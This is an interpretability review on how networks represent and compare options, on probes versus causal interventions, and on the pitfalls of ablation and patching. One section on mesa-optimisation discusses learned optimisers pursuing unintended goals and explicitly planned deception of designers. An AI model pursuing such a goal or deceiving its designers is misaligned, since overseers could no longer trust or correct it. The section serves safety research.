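Trials that hold the better offer constant can distinguish a unit that tracks the chosen value from one that sums both values. If the better offer stays at 8 while the other varies from 2 to 7, a chosen-value unit's activity will stay constant, while a summing unit's will change. The networks' outputs are some evidence that the networks do compare the offers, because the output for each good followed that good's value only on trials where the network chose that good.

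Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space*, had already shown how misleading a label can be. Their network had 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections, and only the readout learned. It chose between two juices, A and B, with A worth twice as much as the same amount of B. The inputs gave the amounts but not the relative worth, which affected only the readout's training, so the recurrent units had no information about which juice was better.

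Even so, Zhang and colleagues found units for offer value, chosen value and choice among them. Nine of the ten categories that neuroscientists had used for neurons in monkeys appeared, and the tenth is rare in monkeys too. A random mixture of two inputs often resembles their sum, which correlates with the chosen value, or their difference, which correlates with the choice the readout makes. As with the number detectors in untrained image networks, finding such units doesn't show that a network has learned anything about the options.

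### The same choices from different mechanisms

The networks in these three studies choose as the monkeys do and contain the same kinds of unit. In Zhang and colleagues' network the units come from random wiring, in Song and colleagues' they belong to a part that doesn't choose, and in Battista and colleagues' they belong to an organised competition. A researcher therefore couldn't tell which of the three networks she had from its choices or its unit types.

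*Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that even a very simple task can have two very different solutions. A network receives a number and has to output it after a delay. It can hold the number steadily in one direction of activity, or it can store a scaled-down copy and pass it along a chain of directions, amplifying it at each step so that it reaches full size when the output is due. In the example below, the number is 1, the chain has three units, and each step multiplies the activity by ten.

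| Time | Steady unit | Chain, unit 1 | Chain, unit 2 | Chain, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 (output) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions give the right output at time 2. The steady solution needs only small weights, whereas the chain needs large weights but much less activity. The chain is also more sensitive to noise. Adding 0.05 of noise to the first unit at the start changes the steady solution's output to 1.05 and the chain's to 6. Qian and Pehlevan prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in linear networks, where the total activity multiplied by the sensitivity to noise is never less than the square of the delay.

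In the chain, a small push to unit 1 changes the answer a hundred times as much as the same push to unit 3, although unit 3's activity varies more. A researcher who studied only the directions with the most variation would therefore keep unit 3 and discard unit 1. This is a reason for caution about studying only the two or three main directions in Battista and colleagues' networks, because a faint signal for the rejected offer outside those directions could still influence what the network does.

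Qian and Pehlevan found the same split in nonlinear networks that had to remember one of two signals. When training penalized large weights, the networks settled into one of two stable states. When it penalized activity, they used brief sequences of activity that peaked when the answer was due. Qian and Pehlevan also trained networks to reproduce a signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember "left" or "right". In the networks with less activity, pushing the state along a direction in which it varied little could flip the answer. These tasks test memory rather than the weighing of options, but the sequential choice task also requires memory, since a network has to hold the first offer until the second arrives.

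Battista and colleagues' 20 networks all reached similar solutions from different random starting weights. But they shared one architecture and one training method, and training methods favor some solutions over others. For their linear memory task, Qian and Pehlevan show that ordinary training from small starting weights leads to a solution close to the one with the smallest weights. The agreement among the 20 networks shows that this kind of training reliably produces mutual inhibition between the options. Training with a penalty on activity would show whether networks can make the same choices without that inhibition.

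## Do networks represent options they do not choose?

The designers of Battista and colleagues' networks had already divided every situation into options. Many networks get less help. A multiple-choice question still lists the options, but a chess input shows only where the pieces stand, and the options follow from the rules. A language model that has to end a line of verse with a rhyme must come up with the candidate words itself.

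A score in the output layer is poor evidence that a network represents an option, because engineers design the output to score every token or every legal move. Researchers get better evidence by finding the rejected option in the activations of earlier layers while the network is choosing something else, then strengthening or weakening it there and checking whether the choice changes.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan from a search. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions. A *search* generates several plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A network can therefore plan without searching if it generates only one plan.

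### Picking an answer, then finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model has to work out which option is right and which letter belongs to it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined how Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B do this. They used 2,365 school science questions with four options each, and 100 artificial questions. A typical artificial prompt includes a statement that an object is white, a question about its colour, and the options white, grey, black and brown, labelled A to D. Every prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

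A probe at the line break after each option can predict whether the model will choose that option. A second probe, with four possible outputs, predicts which option the model will choose. In the middle layers, this second probe succeeds at the line break after the last option, before the model has reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", it succeeds only in late layers.

The letters normally follow the order of the options, so the second probe could be reading either the winner's position in the list or its letter. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the text in the same order, so the options might be labeled C, A, D and B.

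| Where the probe reads | Position of the winner | Letter of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | Readable | Not readable |
| "Answer: (", late layers | Not readable | Readable |

The researchers conclude that the model first selects an option by its content and later binds it to a letter. The evidence for late binding is good. When the researchers copied the directions read by the four-way probe from one run into another, the answer changed strongly if they did so at the final bracket, but hardly at all if they did so at the line break after the last option. The early winner signal is readable, but these tests don't show that the model uses it. The final step could instead draw on the separate signals at each option's line break.

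Those separate signals affect the answer. Suppose the original prompt has white as A and grey as B, and an altered prompt swaps the two colours, so the right answer changes from A to B. The researchers copied the strength of the "this option is right" signal from the original prompt into the altered one, matching the options either by letter or by content. The table shows how far this moved the score of the original answer, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the score returned to its original value.

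| Options matched by | What the altered prompt swaps | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Letters | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Letter | Contents | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Content | Letters | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Content | Contents | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that the signal means "this option is right", so moving it to a rejected option makes the model more likely to choose that option. White is the right answer in both prompts, so matching by content replaces one strong signal with another and should change nothing. Matching by letter puts the strong signal on grey, and the model's answer then moves towards grey's letter.

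The model evaluates the options one by one, including those it rejects. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of option A can't depend on options B to D, and whatever it computes about A at that point is an evaluation of A alone. On the artificial questions, the option with the strongest signal was the model's answer every time, from layer 12 onwards in Llama. But the probe learned only from the labels "chosen" and "not chosen", and a colour either matches the question or doesn't, so these evaluations may be no finer than pass or fail. One could test whether they are graded by checking whether the strongest signal among the three rejected options belongs to the model's second choice.

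Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, had already traced the last part of this process. They gave three models the same question twice, with the right answer under different letters, and copied activations between the two runs at the last token of the prompt. In Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, the copied activations changed the answer from layer 24 onwards, and a single attention head in that layer was responsible. In each later layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on the letters' scores. The MLPs also raised the scores of all four letters by about the same amount, so they seem to mark which letters are possible answers without ranking them.

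When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's activations first favoured A to D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct label only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the chosen option's position and layer 29 its label, which agrees with the later account of binding. But they examined only the last token, and the model could have finished evaluating the options by then.

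### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, which tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. In a single pass, the network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can look for information about a move on the square where the piece would land.

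The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move, and sometimes more. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Then they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, chosen to strongly affect Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

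They measured the effect on the *log odds* of the winning move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential had an average effect of only 0.55.

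One attention head often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe also found the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

These results show that Leela's choice of move depends on what it would play next. A network that represented only the line it intended to play could produce all of them. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, and they kept only the puzzles where Leela chose the winning line.

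### Two lines at once

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth move in Leela, and faint traces of the seventh. Cruz also tested 609 positions with two good first moves, A and B, each starting a different three-move line. Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to play the first move of line A, and the same held with A and B swapped.

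The output step alone could cause that shift. Leela turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers one score raises the other probabilities. Suppose A and B both have a score of 2 and the patch lowers B's score to 1. A's probability rises from 50% to *e*²/(*e*² + *e*¹), or 73%, although its score hasn't changed.

The experiment shows that the later moves of both lines affect the scores of their first moves in the same pass, but it doesn't reveal a special mechanism for comparing lines. This is the best evidence that Leela looks ahead along more than one line. Its main weakness is that Leela was evenly split in all the positions used, so they can't show how often it looks ahead along lines it clearly rejects. Cruz also warns that the results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

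### A winning line that the network rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) study clear rejections in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to read its preferred move after each layer. In many puzzles a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the network then played something else. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them.

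Leela still represented the winning line in puzzles it failed to solve. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect on the first move's score, though a somewhat smaller one than in solved puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one position with a forced checkmate, Leela gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the single attention weight that links the third move to the first reduced this to 1.0%, so Leela was using look-ahead to support a move it didn't play.

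A preference for safety seems to override the winning move. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must be changing the answer, much as a late MLP sets the wrong count in Llama 3.2 3B.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the shift also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than recover forgotten solutions. It may simply favour sacrifices, which are often right in puzzles.

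In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the winning move than after the move it played. But the researchers got these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again, so we can't infer that Leela had both values available when it chose. They tested for look-ahead only behind the winning move. Leela may have played the quiet move because moves like it are usually good, in which case it was weighing a calculated line against a general habit rather than against another calculated line.

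### Sokoban: one plan, or rivals?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such games, known as a DRC. It has three recurrent layers that work on a grid of numbers matching the board, and it runs through them three times before each move. It learns from reward alone, without a built-in model of what each move does. It solves more levels when given a few extra steps to process the starting position, which made people suspect that it plans.

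Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the network's activations for each square to predict the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Similar probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes changed when blocked. They also became more accurate when the network had extra time.

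The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions instead.

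| Layer | Agent's route | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the represented plan guides what the agent does, but weaker evidence that the agent chooses between plans. Bush and colleagues describe the process as parallel search in two directions, but the parts they saw growing in parallel mostly belonged to one plan, such as routes for different boxes. Their probe also gives only one answer per square, so if the network represented both "down" and "right" for the same box, the probe would report only the stronger one. A plan that changes over time could also be a single plan being corrected.

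Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with a network of the same design. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and changing what the probe read often changed the network's move. But they couldn't find a quantity representing how good a plan was, or evidence that the network held two plans at the same time. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

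Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later revised this account of the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They inspected its 96 *channels* directly instead of using probes. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board, and they found that 59 of the channels represent paths. For example, a high number in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the two groups differ in size, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%.

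The weights between channels show how the plan forms:

1. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets.
2. At each pass, its weights extend every piece by a square or so, usually straight ahead and sometimes round a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where paths in different directions meet on a square, each suppresses the others until one remains.

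Because each direction has its own channels, the network can represent competing routes at the same time. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, either down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at the first step, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

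So this network generates at least two candidates and selects one through a kind of mutual suppression, which was also found in Battista and colleagues' networks. The demonstration used a single specially built level, but the same suppressing weights appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

The network evaluates the candidates in a way that is less like a textbook search. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a good score for a plan should fall as the plan gets longer, but the strength of a path doesn't fall this way. The network tends to take shorter routes, without measuring their length, because they join up sooner. If both ends grow by one square per pass, a gap of six squares closes after three passes and a gap of ten after five, and by then the shorter route may have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make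 the network take the longer of two routes.

### Words chosen before the line begins

Unlike a chess player, who chooses from a fixed set of moves, a poet can end a line with almost any word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

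When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they suppressed it and added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though this spoiled the rhyme. In both cases the model changed the earlier words of the line to suit the new ending, not just the last word.

The substitution shows that a word represented at the line break can shape the whole line, but not that the model represented "green" as an option on its own, because the researchers supplied it. The suppression is better evidence about rejected options, since "habit" was active beforehand and the model used it once "rabbit" was suppressed. Even so, the model could have arrived at "habit" anew after the suppression. Suppressing only "habit" and checking whether "rabbit" becomes more likely would test whether the two words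 compete.

None of this shows how the model ranks the two words, or whether it works out what sort of line each would need before choosing. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that this method's explanations apply only to the prompt studied. Their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any level.

### Does a network have to search to be an optimiser?

Whether networks compare options matters to researchers who worry about the goals that AI systems acquire in training. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. If training produces such a network, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. They are concerned that its internal objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on, and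 that it could then find effective new ways to pursue the wrong goal.

By this definition, a network that follows one excellent plan and never represents an alternative is not an optimiser, so the evidence that Leela looks ahead wasn't enough to show that it is one. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser, with path strength as its learned measure of value. It generates rival paths, eliminates blocked ones and selects among the rest, which meets most of the definition. The claim is weakest on the objective, because the network has no explicit score for how good a finished plan is. Its paths compete, and short ones usually win. Someone who requires an explicit score could reasonably reject the claim that the network is an optimiser.

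Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. A *selection* process can try many possibilities, get feedback on each and output the best, and it loses only time on failed attempts. A *control* process gets one attempt, and everything it does along the way affects the result. For example, a heat-seeking missile corrects its course as it flies and may never represent any path other than the one it is on.

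Selection and control often occur together. A conventional chess program is a controller from the outside, since it can't take moves back, but it chooses each move by selection. The Sokoban network has the same structure on a small scale. Demski admits being unable to define the boundary exactly, and suggests the difference may lie partly in how we analyse a system.

The contrast matters because a system could be a powerful controller without comparing options. Demski thinks such a system might still be badly misaligned, meaning that it steers towards outcomes its designers didn't want, but it would not do so by explicitly planning to deceive them. Finding no rejected options inside a network would therefore rule out explicitly planned deception, but not misalignment.

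*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an online essay from 2022, argues that training shouldn't be expected to produce internal search, because a search uses most of its computation on candidates it discards. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and training rewards it for low error, not for being a short and elegant program. A large collection of specialised rules that lead straight to good answers might use that computation better.

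The Sokoban results weaken this argument in two ways. The network applies the same weights to every square at once, whether or not a path is there, so representing a second path takes almost no extra computation. The network can also take more steps, so its computation isn't really fixed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. A language model can similarly gain computation by writing out its reasoning and comparing alternatives there.

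Leela can't gain time in this way when its search program is off, because it makes only one pass through its 15 layers. It still learned to look several moves ahead, which a strict version of the argument wouldn't predict. But its final layers often discard the result of this look-ahead in favour of a safe-looking move. Preferring safe-looking moves is the sort of specialised rule that, according to the argument, training should favour.

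## When does a readable quantity show that the network uses it?

Probes have found the right count inside language models that answer wrongly, and a winning line inside a chess network that plays a different move. In a simpler network, researchers can compare, layer by layer, what a probe can read with what changes the answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) made this comparison in a network they had trained to count blocks.

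Their network is a *vision transformer*, whose tokens are square patches of a picture. It also has a *summary token* (the CLS token), which stands for no patch and supplies the answer at the end. The network had 12 layers and had already learned to classify photographs. Huang and Chang trained it further on pictures of one to ten black blocks, with 100 pictures for each number, a quarter of them held back for testing. Each block was a square that filled one patch or a rectangle that filled three. One rectangle has more black than two squares, so adding up the dark area wouldn't give the number of blocks. The network gave the right number for every picture, including the test pictures.

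### Six transplants

The main example uses a picture with two blocks, a square A and a rectangle B, and a copy without B. The network answers 2 for the original and 1 for the copy. Huang and Chang patched activations between the two runs in six ways, one layer at a time.

| What they copied | Direction | Change in the answer | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's tokens | Two-block run into one-block run | 1 to 2 | Early layers |
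| The empty patches in B's place | One-block run into two-block run | 2 to 1 | Early layers |
| A's token | Two-block run into one-block run | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| A's token | One-block run into two-block run | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
| Summary token | Two-block run into one-block run | 1 to 2 | Last layers |
| Summary token | One-block run into two-block run | 2 to 1 | Last layers |

The results for A are surprising because A is in both pictures, so copying its token neither adds nor removes a block. By the middle layers, the token must contain some information about the rest of the picture.

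The researchers then trained linear probes to read the number of blocks from one block token, one empty patch and the summary token. All the probes did badly in the early layers. In the middle layers, the probe on the summary token rose above 90% accuracy, although copying that token in those layers didn't change the answer. The probes on block tokens were still imprecise in the middle layers and passed 90% only in the last layers, where copying a block token no longer had any effect.

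Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention reads from the block tokens through the middle layers and writes to the summary token until near the final layer. By then the count can be read from almost any token, but only the summary token still affects the output.

### How far the mismatch goes

Part of the late result is inevitable, because after the last attention step nothing in a block token can reach the summary token. Copying a block token at that point can't change the answer, whatever can be decoded from it with a probe. The researchers also tested earlier layers by copying the rectangle's tokens from a four-block picture into a picture that contained only the rectangle. This changed the answer from 1 to 2 when they copied at the seventh to ninth layers but not from the tenth onwards, although attention could still have passed the information on from the tenth.

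The same test suggests why probes read the middle-layer block tokens poorly. The source picture had four blocks, yet the answer rose only to 2. Copying one square's token as well raised it to 3 in two of the layers, and copying two squares' tokens never raised it to 4. The block tokens may therefore encode something less precise than the total, such as whether there are other blocks. A probe with ten possible answers would score badly on that, but one that only had to distinguish one block from several might do well. The probes may also have had too little training data. They were trained on about 750 pictures, with 768 numbers for each token, so a linear probe could fit accidental patterns. But the same kind of probe succeeded elsewhere in the network, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

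The null result for the summary token is less certain because later layers add to the token after the patch. In this made-up example, each number is the score for "two" minus the score for "one".

| Run | In the summary token at a middle layer | Added by later layers | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | +2 | +5 | +7 | 2 |
| One block | −2 | −5 | −7 | 1 |
| One block, summary token copied from the two-block run | +2 | −5 | −3 | 1 |

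Here the network does use the early count, and the patch moves the score by 4, but the later additions outweigh it. Huang and Chang measured this difference in scores but based their conclusions on whether the answer flipped. One could test whether the count the summary token already holds is enough by stopping the token from attending to the blocks after the middle layers.

All the results come from one trained network and 20 pairs of pictures, but the general pattern also appears in larger models. When Che and colleagues patched a vision-language model, they found that image tokens lost most of their influence partway through it. Alghisi and colleagues also found two stages when they patched image tokens, and the change between stages was sharper in models that had learned to write the objects' coordinates first.

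### A running count of open brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar mismatch for a running count. They trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with at least 20 types of bracket. The count is the *depth*, the number of brackets still open, so in ([{}]) it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. On harder versions of the task, a probe's readings correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link.

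The score measured whether the network closed each bracket with the right type, which depth alone can't determine. The depth is 2 after both ([ and [{, but the first needs ] next and the second needs }. The network has to identify which bracket is open, and depth could help it do that. Sharma and colleagues edited the quantities that determine where attention goes and found that the readable directions do influence it. Removing a quantity from the residual stream can therefore have no effect even though the network uses it elsewhere or has already used it.

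### Probes that learn the task

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used activations from the language model ELMo to label each word of a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

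| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising.

Defenders of probing accept that it needs baselines but dispute the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike any in real language because it gives a word such as "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. The best strategy is therefore to purely memorise each word's label.

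*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on a control task even though other tests indicated that it could learn little by itself. The activations contain each word's identity, so a probe can use them to predict even random labels.

For counts, a shortcut is a greater danger than memorising. One control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among steps at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position is a known shortcut. A researcher could likewise shuffle the true counts among prompts of the same length. A probe that reads only length would do equally well with the real and shuffled counts, but a probe that reads number would do worse with the shuffled ones. The shuffle wouldn't help with Venkatesh's lists of apples, because lists of the same length always have the same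 count.

### Units that the network can do without

A unit can respond strongly to one kind of input and still be dispensable. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored the selectivity of units in image classifiers as

(*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

where *μ*_max is a unit's average activation for its favourite class and *μ*_rest its average for the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then silenced units one by one. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage was only 0.095. In a network that classified small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

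Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their selectivity score is low for a unit with a little information about every class, but they got similar results with a direct measure of information. They tested selectivity for classes and did not test features such as number. Silencing one unit is also a weak test if other units carry the same signal. If ten units track the same count and the next layer averages them, that layer can still get the count from nine. Testing whether a network uses its numerosity-selective units therefore requires removing them as a group and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from removing equally large and equally active groups of other units.

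### Damage that has nothing to do with number

Setting a unit to zero can harm a network for reasons that have little to do with the information the unit carries. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and a later unit subtracts 10 from it. Zeroing the first unit makes the result −10, far outside its usual range of −1 to 1, while replacing the activation with its average of 10 makes the result 0. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) uses averages for this reason, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with them. In Morcos and colleagues' networks, however, averages did more damage than zeros.

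*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with an average removes only information that varies across the inputs used to compute that average. If a researcher averages over displays with the same dot area and outline but different numbers of dots, the replacement removes information about number and keeps information about area and outline.

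Some parts of a network are sensitive to almost any disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removals in an image classifier with other disturbances. One test replaced a block's activation with the same block's activation from another image. Ranking the 12 blocks by the damage from these swaps gave almost the same order as ranking them by the damage from removal, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The swaps did more harm than removal in seven blocks and significantly less in none. A swap disturbs the network about √2 times as much as replacing the activation with its average, because the difference between two independent samples has twice the variance of one. Much of the damage therefore reflects the size and location of the disturbance rather than the lost content.

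Removing six random directions is a weak control for removing the six count directions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because random directions usually contain much less activity. But removing the count directions harmed almost only the prediction of line breaks, whereas general damage would have affected other predictions too.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, checked for general damage in a different way. They broke down a probe for truth in the language model Gemma 2 9B into features. Only about 12% of the probe's most heavily weighted features were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the model hadn't simply broken down. They had selected the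 shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which favours a large effect. On statements they hadn't used for the selection, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

Ablation can also miss a part that the network uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, where later components compensate for one that researchers have removed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats an ablation as a test of a model with an input, an output and one on/off variable, so an ablation can show that a part matters but not that it represents "six".

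### States that the network never enters

Patching can specify the content, but it may combine activations that never occur together. Suppose the joint state of two units always lies within a distance of 1 from zero. One run puts them at (0.9, 0) and another at (0, 0.9). Copying the first unit's value into the second run gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from zero, so no input produces that state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping individual units between enough pairs of runs must create such states.

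Huang and Chang's transplant of A's token creates a mixture of this kind, because the token carries information about a second block but the place where that block should be is empty. The changed answer shows that the token *can* influence the count, but it is weaker evidence about what the token does with an ordinary picture.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) identifies a more deceptive case, in which a patch gives exactly the predicted answer through a route the network doesn't normally use. The paper's toy example works as a dot counter with three hidden units. For *n* dots, H1 and H3 both equal *n* and H2 is always 0. The answer is 2 × H2 + H3, so H1 has no effect on it, and H2 would have one only if it were nonzero.

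| Patch from a five-dot run into a one-dot run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The sum of H1 and H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch raises H1 + H2 from 1 to 5, its value in the five-dot run, by adding 2 to each unit. The sum correlates with number because of H1 and influences the answer because of H2. A researcher who saw only the answer would conclude that the network stores its count in H1 + H2, when it uses H3.

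Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, an early language model, on a task where it had to name the person who receives something. The direction seemed to encode the order of two names, but it lay in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little. They don't reject patching, and they also found a direction in the residual stream that does encode the order. They confirmed its role by tracing how other parts of the model produce and use it.

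In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the test and the evidence. The test removes the part of a patched direction that has no effect on the next step, then repeats the patch with the rest. If the patch loses much of its effect, the direction is classed as an illusion. Wu and colleagues show that H3 itself fails the test in the toy network, because the answer drops from 5 to 1.8.

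That calculation shortens the remaining part of the direction. If its full length is restored, as it was in the original experiments according to the reply, H3 gives 5 again, and the misleading sum also gives 5. Without the rescaling, the sum gives 2.6 and looks better than H3. The test can't identify the right direction in this example with or without rescaling, so the criticism is still correct, though not quite for the reason given.

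Wu and colleagues also note that patches in the disputed layers of GPT-2 changed the answer to the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any structure, not as a convincing illusion. For counts, a patch should likewise produce the predicted number in most cases, not just raise its score slightly.

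An unusual state can be harmless. The correct patch of H3 leaves H1 at 1 and H3 at 5, a combination that no picture produces, but this doesn't affect the answer because nothing reads H1. The patch of H1 + H2 is harmful because it activates an otherwise inactive unit that the answer depends on. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls harmful departures from normal states "pernicious" and builds cases with known answers to test methods for detecting them.

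### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Researchers can test a whole procedure as well as a single quantity. Suppose a network counts the dots on the left, *L*, and on the right, *R*, and then adds them. To test this with *causal abstraction*, a researcher looks for a map that assigns part of the activations to *L*, then replaces that part with its value from another picture. If the first picture has 2 + 3 dots and the second has 4 + 1, the answer should change from 5 to 4 + 3 = 7, even though both pictures have 5 dots. The share of swaps that give the predicted output measures how well the procedure fits the network.

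Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under conditions that they consider reasonable:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
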